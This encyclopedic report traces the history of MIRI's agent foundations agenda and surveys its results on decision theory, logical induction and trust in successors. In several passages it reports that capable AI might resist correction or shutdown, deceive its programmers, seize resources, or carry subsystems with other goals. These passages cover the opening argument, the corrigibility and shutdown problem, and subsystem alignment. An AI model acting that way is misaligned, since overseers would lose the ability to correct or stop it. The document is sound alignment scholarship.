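# Agent foundations: the name and scope of MIRI's research agenda on idealized agency

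## Where the name came from and what it first covered

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what it means for an agent to reason, decide and pursue goals well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on reducing risks from advanced AI, set out the programme in 2014 and gave it this name in 2016. Other researchers have since applied the name to a wider range of work. Even when used only for MIRI's own research, the name has meant either the whole 2014 agenda or just the largest of its three parts.

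MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Open Philanthropy, which has funded MIRI, describes the institute's early work as mostly public writing, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to technical research.

An agent, in this literature, is a system that forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. An idealized agent is a mathematical description of such a system that leaves out some of the limits of real ones, such as finite computing time. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the paper that launched the programme, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) define an "aligned" system as a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

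Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both researchers at MIRI, began their case for worrying by arguing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system much more capable than people would therefore have, by default, a reason to take resources that people are using and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to change it.

Soares and Fallenstein begin their case for theory with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. It used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate designs, to make an oscillator. The algorithm produced a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that design on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good behaviour in a test setting does not guarantee good behaviour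 outside it, especially for a system that can devise plans its programmers never imagined.

So they wanted a formal understanding in addition to tests, consisting of an exact statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why anyone should expect a particular working system to solve it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but the problem can be stated earlier, and most of the 2014 agenda tries to state it. Their precedent was chess, which Claude Shannon described in 1950 as a search through a tree of moves too large for any machine to build in full.

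### How the name arose

The paper came out in December 2014 without the words "agent foundations" in its title. The phrase appeared in public on 18 March 2015, when MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical discussion of the agenda's problems and similar ones. The forum had already been running privately for several months, so the phrase may be nearly as old as the paper. According to the welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog Less Wrong. The post listed general advances in machine learning, general philosophy of mind and "non-technical philosophizing" as off topic.

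The agenda itself got the name because MIRI started a second one. On 4 May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a research programme on machine learning, which would take up most of the time of half its research team. On 15 July 2016 MIRI added a note to its original announcement of the older agenda, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, giving the overview paper a new title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI explained that the new title should help readers tell the older agenda from the machine-learning one. Three weeks later, in a strategy update, MIRI (2016) referred to "our 2014 research agenda (the 'agent foundations' agenda)". The paper appeared under its new title in 2017, in the Springer anthology *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*.

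Later histories tend to apply the name to work that predates it. Open Philanthropy, for instance, describes MIRI as pursuing an "Agent Foundations" agenda from 2013, when MIRI changed its own name, but the agenda wasn't called that or anything similar until 2016.

The phrase "agent foundations" does not occur in the 2014 text. In the revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), it occurs only in the title. Soares and Fallenstein write of "foundational research" and of giving the field of general intelligence "theoretical foundations", but they never define agent foundations or use it as a term. The closest thing to an official definition is on MIRI's web page of the same title, where "formal agent foundations" means the basic conceptual tools and theory most likely to help engineers build beneficial systems later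 on. This definition gives a purpose and a style of work, but it is so loose that it would include a good deal that the agenda left out.

The revision changed more than the title, and most of the other changes toned the paper down. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had written that, "barring catastrophe", it seemed clear that AI would one day match or exceed human general intelligence. In the revision they made this conditional on progress continuing unabated. They had also written that in safety-critical applications the theory must come first, which they narrowed to "certain theoretical insights". They cut a passage about the chagrin researchers would feel if, decades later, they urgently needed a mature theory of how to keep AI systems correctable and found the field no further along.

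A MIRI staff member later gave two reasons for the name in a comment on the forum thread *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*. The thread's opening post credits a comment on MIRI's work to "Rob", so the writer is probably Rob Bensinger, MIRI's research communications manager in 2016. One reason, the need to distinguish the agenda from the machine-learning one, agrees with the note of July 2016. The other was that some people had thought "agent foundations" better indicated the kind of research MIRI was doing. He named the computer scientist Stuart Russell as one of them, but with a question mark, and this comment is the only source for Russell's role.

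The same commenter thought "agency foundations" might have been a better name, because hardly anyone should want the first very capable AI systems to be agents in every sense of the word. The aim was to understand the components of agency, such as planning, self-modelling and optimization, not to build an open-ended optimizer. A newcomer could easily mistake "agent foundations" for a plan to build agents.

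### The three challenges and the six topics

Soares and Fallenstein organized the agenda around three questions: how to create an agent that reliably pursues its goals; how to make sure it helps its programmers correct it, given that early versions will contain mistakes; and how to specify beneficial goals. They grouped six topics under these questions, each with its own supporting paper, and stated fifteen open problems.

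| Challenge | Topic | Subject | Stated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent design | Realistic world-models | Learning about a world that contains the learner | 2 |
| Highly reliable agent design | Decision theory | What makes one available action the best | 2 |
| Highly reliable agent design | Logical uncertainty | Reasoning without knowing everything that follows from what one knows | 2 |
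| Highly reliable agent design | Vingean reflection | Reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself | 2 |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | Agents that do not resist correction or shutdown | 3 |
| Value specification | Value learning | Agents that learn what to value | 4 |

The shutdown problem, the toy version of corrigibility, is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to press the button itself or keep others away from it. The case for value learning is that nobody can write out human intentions in full as code, so a system would have to learn them from examples. Those examples can mislead the system. For instance, a training set that labels happy people as good may teach it to value human-shaped machines that imitate happiness.

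Four of the six topics and eight of the fifteen problems belong to highly reliable agent design, because it raised the most questions that someone could start working on immediately. The split does not reflect importance, since Soares and Fallenstein call a solution to value learning "vital" and think that a reliable agent with the wrong goals would do no good.

The first of MIRI's four criteria for choosing topics was tractability, meaning that a problem had to be concrete and open to immediate progress. Most of the work of aligning a real superhuman system would have to wait for designs of such systems, and MIRI preferred problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

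They also wanted problems that few others were working on. They called program verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software does what it should, "absolutely crucial" to very reliable programs, but they left it out mainly because an active community was already working on it. The agenda is therefore not a complete list of what safe AI requires.

The last two criteria were that a problem be focused and that people could not safely delegate it to machines. A problem is focused if solving it helps people build aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones. Computer vision fails the delegation test because most agents with a goal have an incentive to see better, and a capable automated engineer could improve machine vision even if its own were poor. Error tolerance passes because a system with incentives to deceive its programmers cannot be trusted to design a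 system without such incentives.

The chosen topics fit the criterion of focus worst, and Soares and Fallenstein partly admit this. They report that some readers thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory, and that an alignment agenda should put more weight on constraining AI or teaching it values. They concede that progress on these topics might make intelligent systems easier to design in general, but reply that it would help much more with aligned systems, because designers can judge a practical shortcut better once they know exactly what it is a shortcut to. In 2014 they wrote that this would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design, and in the revision they changed the word to "markedly". They support both versions of the claim with the analogy to chess, not with measurements.

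### The machine-learning agenda

The second agenda began from a narrower assumption than MIRI's general research, which was agnostic about when very capable AI would arrive and whether it would resemble the machine learning of the day. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) surveyed eight research areas, asking what design principles would keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems became more intelligent and autonomous.

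MIRI's advance announcement gave examples for several of the eight areas. In one, a classifier learns to recognize tanks from images in which every tank is under clouds and everything else is in sunshine. When shown a tank on a sunny day, it should detect that its training does not settle the answer and request clarification. In another, a person is training a system to write original stories but cannot easily tell from a story whether it is plagiarized, so the system should also supply a report that helps the person judge. In a third, a system trained on a hundred burritos should make ordinary burritos rather than tiny ones, even though tiny ones are cheaper and still count as burritos. Other areas dealt with side effects and with "mild optimization", meaning systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough.

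The new agenda overlapped a fair amount with the 2014 one. A chart in *New paper*, the MIRI post that announced the work, matches "impact measures" in the new agenda with "domesticity" in the old one. Both terms refer to the problem of limiting how much an AI changes the world. In the same post, MIRI allotted about half of its time to each agenda.

That division did not last long. By July 2017, MIRI (2017) was reporting that Jessica Taylor, who had led the new agenda, and Patrick LaVictoire, another of its authors, had left. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI wrote that it had reduced its focus on the agenda because it had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research so far, though it still considered the problems highly important and regularly returned to them. According to an outside wiki entry, Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, the agenda "got cancelled" when Taylor and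 LaVictoire left. MIRI never used that word, but the difference is small in practice because the researchers who had been working on the agenda had moved on to other projects.

### Two senses of one label

While it lasted, the second agenda changed MIRI's work under the first. In its August 2016 plans, MIRI assigned error tolerance and value specification mainly to the machine-learning group, while Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant and others concentrated on logical uncertainty, decision theory and the problem of an agent learning about a world that contains it. The agent foundations agenda still formally had three parts, but in practice it was coming to mean only the part that covered these last three topics.

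MIRI's results also leaned toward highly reliable agent design, even before the split. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* rates progress in 2015 and 2016 from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Logical uncertainty, taken together with the problem of the learner inside its world, got 5 in both years. Decision theory got 3 in both years, and Vingean reflection rose from 3 to 4. Error tolerance got 1 in both years, and value specification rose from 1 to 2. Because the scores are MIRI's own and reward depth over breadth, they are weak evidence of how good the work was, but better evidence of where MIRI thought it was making progress.

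The name therefore has two senses. In the wide sense, agent foundations covers everything in the 2014 agenda, including corrigibility and value learning. MIRI still used it this way in 2017, when it listed error tolerance and value specification among the "bins" of the agent foundations agenda. In the narrow sense, it means only highly reliable agent design, often shortened to HRAD. According to Issawiki, some people may use the narrow sense because MIRI seems to have spent most of its effort on HRAD. This is a guess with no quoted examples, but the division of labour and the scores make it plausible.

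The words "narrow" and "broad" can mislead. In the thread *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, "narrow" refers to the research directions in the agenda document, which is the wide sense in this report, and "broad" refers to any research that seeks a foundational understanding of agency.

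## What the theory shows about decisions, logical uncertainty and trust in successors

Most of the theorems in highly reliable agent design concern decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. In all three, an agent has to reason about algorithms, often including its own, without being able to run them to see what they do.

### The near-copy dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose the first player's payoffs are these, and the second player's mirror them:

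| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose also that the other player is a near-copy of the first and makes the same choice 98% of the time. If the first player holds the other's choice fixed, defecting always gives a higher payoff: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But the first player can also treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. The expected payoff is then 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 0 = 2.94 for cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08 for defecting. By this calculation, cooperating is better whenever the two players make the same choice more than five times in seven.

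Causal decision theory rates an action by what it physically causes, and it recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of oneself. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken it, and it recommends cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein thought the causal answer was wrong because the two choices cannot differ, even though neither causes the other. They left open how to treat a copy that matches only 98% of the time, or one that runs the same algorithm in another programming language.

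Evidential reasoning does not always give the right answer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them fatal cancer. Abstaining is evidence against having the lesion, so a standard evidential agent abstains, and gives up a pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer. Agents that follow some refined versions of evidential theory do smoke, but those versions lose the advantage that evidential theory has in other puzzles.

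The near-copy's choice tracks the player's because both come from the same reasoning, while the cancer doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. Turning this difference into a rule requires logical counterfactuals, meaning an account of what would be true if a fixed algorithm gave a different output. These are hard to define because a deterministic program has only one output on a given input, so supposing that it gives another contradicts its code, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The usual way around this is to change one event and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, but that also holds the copy's choice fixed, which was the original problem with causal reasoning.

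Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares propose that an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best results, given that the output will be the same wherever that function is computed. They compare the agent and its twin to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one calculator give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other will show for the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence". When a functional agent imagines itself defecting, it imagines its twin defecting too, so it cooperates. When it imagines itself smoking, it imagines its risk of cancer staying the same, so it smokes.

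The main test is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Functional agents take only the closed box and usually get $1,000,000, while causal agents take both and usually get $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that someone could rig a dilemma to reward any rule, even one that picks the first action in alphabetical order, but they point out that this predictor responds only to which choice she expects, not to how the agent reaches it.

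They also note that a causal agent would bind itself in advance to take one box, but would refuse to bind itself not to smoke. This is good evidence that the two cases differ, but it doesn't settle the two sides' disagreement over whether taking one box is rational once the money is in place.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying, so causal and evidential agents refuse. Before the flip, though, a policy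 of paying is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. UDT 1.1 fixes this by choosing the whole policy at once.

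Neither theory supplies the missing account of logical counterfactuals. Functional decision theory needs some way to recognize which other systems compute the agent's function, and a match rate alone, such as the 98% in the example, is not enough. If the other player runs the same program as the agent and a random fault flips its output 2% of the time, then 2.94 and 1.08 are the right figures. If it runs an unrelated program that happened to agree with the agent in 98% of past games, the two choices may be unconnected in this game.

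### Cooperation by proof

If the players can read each other's source code, they can replace some of this counterfactual reasoning with proof. The simplest such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two simulators would simulate each other forever.

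*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which appears in so many MIRI papers that MIRI (2015) released a note by Patrick LaVictoire to explain why.

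Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "S contains a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

If S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, if a system can prove "if φ has a proof in this system, then φ is true", then it can prove φ. A system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove the statement itself.

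Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the programs' code, □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Putting these together, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves A ∧ B.

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different languages. The outcome depends on which action needs a proof. By the same argument, two programs that defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would both defect.

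If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot therefore can't do better than by submitting FairBot too, so a pair of FairBots is in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a recent version of this argument.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For this second proof it uses a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects only where no proof of cooperation exists, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot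 cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

These results are exact, and a computer program confirmed them, but they cover a narrow class of players. Barasz and colleagues ran into several obstacles when they tried to define the best program of this type. Their proofs also put no limit on how long a search may take, although Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. The near-copy falls outside the class. FairBot defects against a player that cooperates only 98% of the time, because it can't prove that the player will cooperate.

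### Logical uncertainty

To explain logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein imagined a black box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a deliberately complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory. But someone who has the complete blueprint may still be unable to work out where the ball will land, and ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it treats reasoners as knowing everything that follows from what they know.

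The assumption comes from the basic law of probability that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

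"Logical Induction" replaces this standard with a weaker one based on a market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. As trading goes on, a slow process of deduction keeps producing theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit. The traders include every strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for efficient computation, and no others.

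The digits of π show how this condition constrains prices. Suppose no efficient method predicts these digits, and the market keeps charging 15 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7" as n grows. A trader could sell one share each time, collect 15 cents and pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 5 cents. It could repeat this forever. The prices of an inexploitable market therefore have to approach 10 cents.

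Other guarantees follow from the same condition. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability, with 1 for theorems and 0 for contradictions. A logical inductor also learns to predict any pattern of truth and falsehood that can be written down in polynomial time, often before it could check the individual statements. It comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices and to trust its future prices more than its present ones, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that a computable logical inductor exists for any process of deduction.

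The algorithm is computable but far from usable. Each day it has to find prices that hold up against a growing collection of trading strategies, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that it uses its resources inefficiently and is "ultimately impractical". It also has no way to choose which questions are worth computing time.

The lack of useful bounds at finite times is a more serious limitation, because faster computers would not remove it. The guarantees hold only in the limit, or asymptotically with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still meets the definition if its prices are changed over a finite stretch of time, so the definition cannot rule out absurd prices on any particular day. Someone with the blueprint of one Rube Goldberg machine gets no assurance about where this ball will land, only that their probabilities for a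 long series of such questions would eventually become sensible.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that builds a smarter successor, or rewrites itself to become smarter, cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every case, because the successor would not be smarter if it could. Reasoning about such a successor, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, therefore has to rely on general facts about how the successor works. Soares and Fallenstein contrast verifying that a military drone will obey its rules of engagement, which existing methods might manage, with verifying an artificial general that has to run an entire war.

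MIRI's researchers started with formal logic, because people already use it where software has to be extremely reliable. Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof in some system S that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. The agent knows that the successor will have a proof of safety for whatever it does. To conclude that these actions will be safe, the agent has to prove in S that "if S proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" for every b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this for every b also proves that every b is safe, including the disastrous ones.

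If the agent proves its own system sound, meaning that it proves □φ → φ for every statement φ, it can also prove that 0 = 1, so the system is inconsistent. This is the Löbian obstacle. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegating is harder than acting because an agent that delegates has to endorse every judgement the other agent might ever make, rather than accept a single one.

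The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they can express statements that refer to themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Each agent can get around the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and form each later system by adding to the previous one the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₃ can then trust a successor that uses T₂, which can trust one that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot trust any successor that reasons at least as well as it does. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred successors instead of three, but the chain still ends, and each agent can prove less than the one that built it.

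Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated the obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, named for the repeating pattern of a tiled floor. The paper also contained two constructions of endless chains of agents in which, as Weaver describes them, each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, describes a problem with one such solution, known as Marcello's Waterfall. An agent whose goal is to press a button at some point can put it off, trusting its successor to press it, and the successor can do the same, so no agent ever presses the button.

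A modified waterfall and a technique called model polymorphism both avoid this procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented model polymorphism in HOL4, a program for checking mathematical proofs. They had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, because a single one would have justified only one round of trust. Large cardinals are infinite sizes so great that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist.

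Even with these solutions, agents lack some ordinary kinds of trust. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can infer that it once had a proof, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer that the theorem is true. Weaver suggested that an agent could act on "φ has a proof" as if it were φ. According to the workshop summary, this solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle. It also doesn't help an agent that wants to save effort by copying the decision of an identical agent in the same situation. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports that the results on Vingean reflection had so far covered only limited decision procedures, such as agents that look for any option above a threshold instead of the best one.

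### Trust without proof

More recent work has mostly dropped the requirement of proof. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Soares and Fallenstein warned that many of the same obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. In March 2025 Demski and colleagues took up Armstrong's idea and published what they call sketches of tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. An agent's properties tile if the agent has no motive to change them when it gets the chance. Causal decision theory does not tile, because an agent that uses it and expects to face Newcomb's predictor would prefer to become an agent that takes only one box.

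The theorem is easy to prove for UDT 1.1. If payoffs depend only on how an agent behaves, the agent can gain nothing by rewriting itself that it couldn't also gain by choosing the new behaviour directly. But a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self. The theorem for UDT 1.0 is more informative about trust, because a UDT 1.0 agent knows only that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, not what they will be.

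This theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must not expect to fail at coordinating with itself. It must also value its future best choice as highly as if it already knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move, and they admit it nearly violates the principle that a parent cannot foresee what a smarter successor will do. An unsigned draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, drops this assumption and instead allows an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns, but its main theorem still needs assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related.

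Logical induction would be a natural way to make an updateless agent realistic, but such an agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some extra coherence rules would solve this problem, but they have no proof yet.

Two other recent papers propose settling for less than full trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a self-improving system to trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every change a system makes to itself come with a proof, so that people can still establish facts about the system as it keeps rewriting itself. This can avoid the Löbian obstacle as long as the system is not allowed to replace the proof checker.

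Abram Demski has since moved further from the original problem. According to his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now studies agents that update on evidence in the ordinary way. His model has two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The open question is when the first should trust the second.

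## How the label has been used since

Agent foundations expanded beyond the 2014 list of topics through work on one of them, realistic world-models, which is the study of how an agent can learn about and act in a world that contains it. The best-known theories of ideal learning place the learner outside the world, and by 2018 two MIRI researchers were tracing most of the agenda's other problems to that assumption.

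### From outside the world to inside it

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a rule for predicting any sequence of data. The learner considers every computer program that could be producing the data and gives a program ℓ bits long a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). It discards programs whose output conflicts with the data and predicts by a weighted vote among the rest. Suppose only two programs remain, of 10 and 13 bits, and they disagree about the next symbol. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of 8/9.

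AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this rule to an agent that acts. At each step it sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. For any sequence of actions, it weights each possible sequence of observations and rewards up to the last step m like this:

w(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The sum runs over every program q that outputs those observations and rewards when given those actions as input. AIXI then works backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the action with the highest weighted total of future reward.

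In this formula, the actions are inputs to the world-program, and nothing inside the program can affect the calculation that picks them. AIXI also needs unlimited computing power, while each of its hypotheses is an ordinary program, so none can contain AIXI itself. A robot that reasoned this way would have no hypothesis in which an anvil falls on its computer and ends the calculation.

Naturalized induction is the problem of finding a replacement for Solomonoff's rule when the learner is inside the world. That rule specifies which hypotheses an outside learner should consider and how to score them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally exact rule for an agent that runs on part of the environment it is learning about.

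Such an agent is also smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and the usual guarantees of Bayesian learning assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever heads are 20 ahead, the learner is more than 99.9% sure that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the tossing continues, tails will eventually be 20 ahead and the learner will be just as sure of 40%, so its beliefs never converge.

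Demski and Garrabrant organized *Embedded Agency*, first published online in 2018, around the agent's place inside the world. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, with Emmy, who has to act in a world she is part of. They sort Emmy's difficulties under four headings, three of which rearrange the 2014 topics. Decision theory keeps its name. Embedded world-models covers naturalized induction and logical uncertainty. Robust delegation groups Vingean reflection with corrigibility and value learning, because a person who builds an AI and an AI that builds its successor both have to entrust their goals to something whose actions they can't foresee.

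The fourth heading, subsystem alignment, has no counterpart among the six topics of 2014. It covers the problem that some of Emmy's parts may work against her. If an agent searches through many possible programs for one that solves a problem, it may find one that pursues a different goal from the agent's. The standard example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans, who have other goals and use contraception.

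Demski and Garrabrant regard all four as aspects of a single problem. This arrangement dropped the old division between reliable agents, error tolerance and value specification. MIRI's narrower sense of "agent foundations" had been based on that division.

In 2018 the Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, partly because alignment research had grown and agent foundations had become only one of several approaches that researchers wanted to discuss.

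### Three strands of later work

In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair, then an independent researcher, defines the term as the still-missing formal foundations on which people in AI alignment hope to build their understanding of powerful AI systems. He compares the hoped-for result to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving objects, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which let them answer questions about the limits of computing.

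In a footnote, Altair divides the people looking for this theory into three groups. Some try to work out what an ideal agent should do, some try to characterize which systems count as agents, and some try to design agents that are safe or limited in principle.

Most of MIRI's theorems concern what an ideal agent should do, and so does much of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" lets an agent hold a set of probability distributions and choose the policy with the best worst case. The learner with the coin could then believe only that heads come up between 40% and 60% of the time, which is true. A 2021 post by Kosoy, subtitled "a formal theory of naturalized induction", addresses the 2014 problem under its original name.

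Altair works mainly on which systems count as agents. He starts from optimization, which he describes as steering a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. He wants a definition that gives sensible answers for a list of test cases, including a ball rolling downhill, biological evolution and a bottle cap. The bottle cap is hard because it keeps the water in a small region of space without having anything like a goal. He also wants to prove that any system that optimizes successfully in a wide range of worlds has to build a model of the world it is in. He finds AIXI useful for comparison but not sufficient for his purposes. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave and isn't aiming for provably safe AI.

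He calls functional decision theory and game theory "core topics in agent foundations" but leaves them out of his programme, because he thinks MIRI has already covered them comparatively well and because they have never interested him much. By 2023, then, someone could work in agent foundations without studying the topics of many of its best-known results.

John Wentworth works on the similar question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside, which he calls the agent-like structure problem. In his work on "natural latents", he looks for concepts that would stay the same across agents with different models of the world. Dovetail, Altair's research group, runs a fellowship in which newer researchers study the same kind of problem, often by explaining and extending old theorems from control theory.

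One of those theorems shows why the problem is hard. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that "model" can mean very little, because an agent may succeed at a simple task by always taking the same action, without predicting anything. Later results in control theory showed that a world model is enough for optimal behaviour, but not that it is necessary.

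Jonathan Richens and colleagues came closer in 2025. They studied agents that see their whole environment and always respond to the same situation in the same way. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Nayebi presents this result as an inspiration for a "natural science of autonomous intelligence". The question is very close to Altair's, but it comes from machine learning and control theory, and researchers can work on it without using MIRI's label.

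Corrigibility, a topic from 2014, remains part of the work on safe or limited agents. Less Wrong's tag page for agent foundations includes a 2023 impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem, Jeremy Gillen's 2025 proposal *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, and a post by Nayebi on formal guarantees of corrigibility.

The same page also shows how loosely people use the label. Its introduction takes most of its open questions from *Embedded Agency*, but the posts below it cover topics as varied as AIXI, thermodynamics, whether Google's Gemini 3 is scheming, and AI for customer service. Some of this is probably careless tagging, but the serious work on the page, such as Kosoy's and Wentworth's, also has few methods in common.

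### Whether the field needs another name

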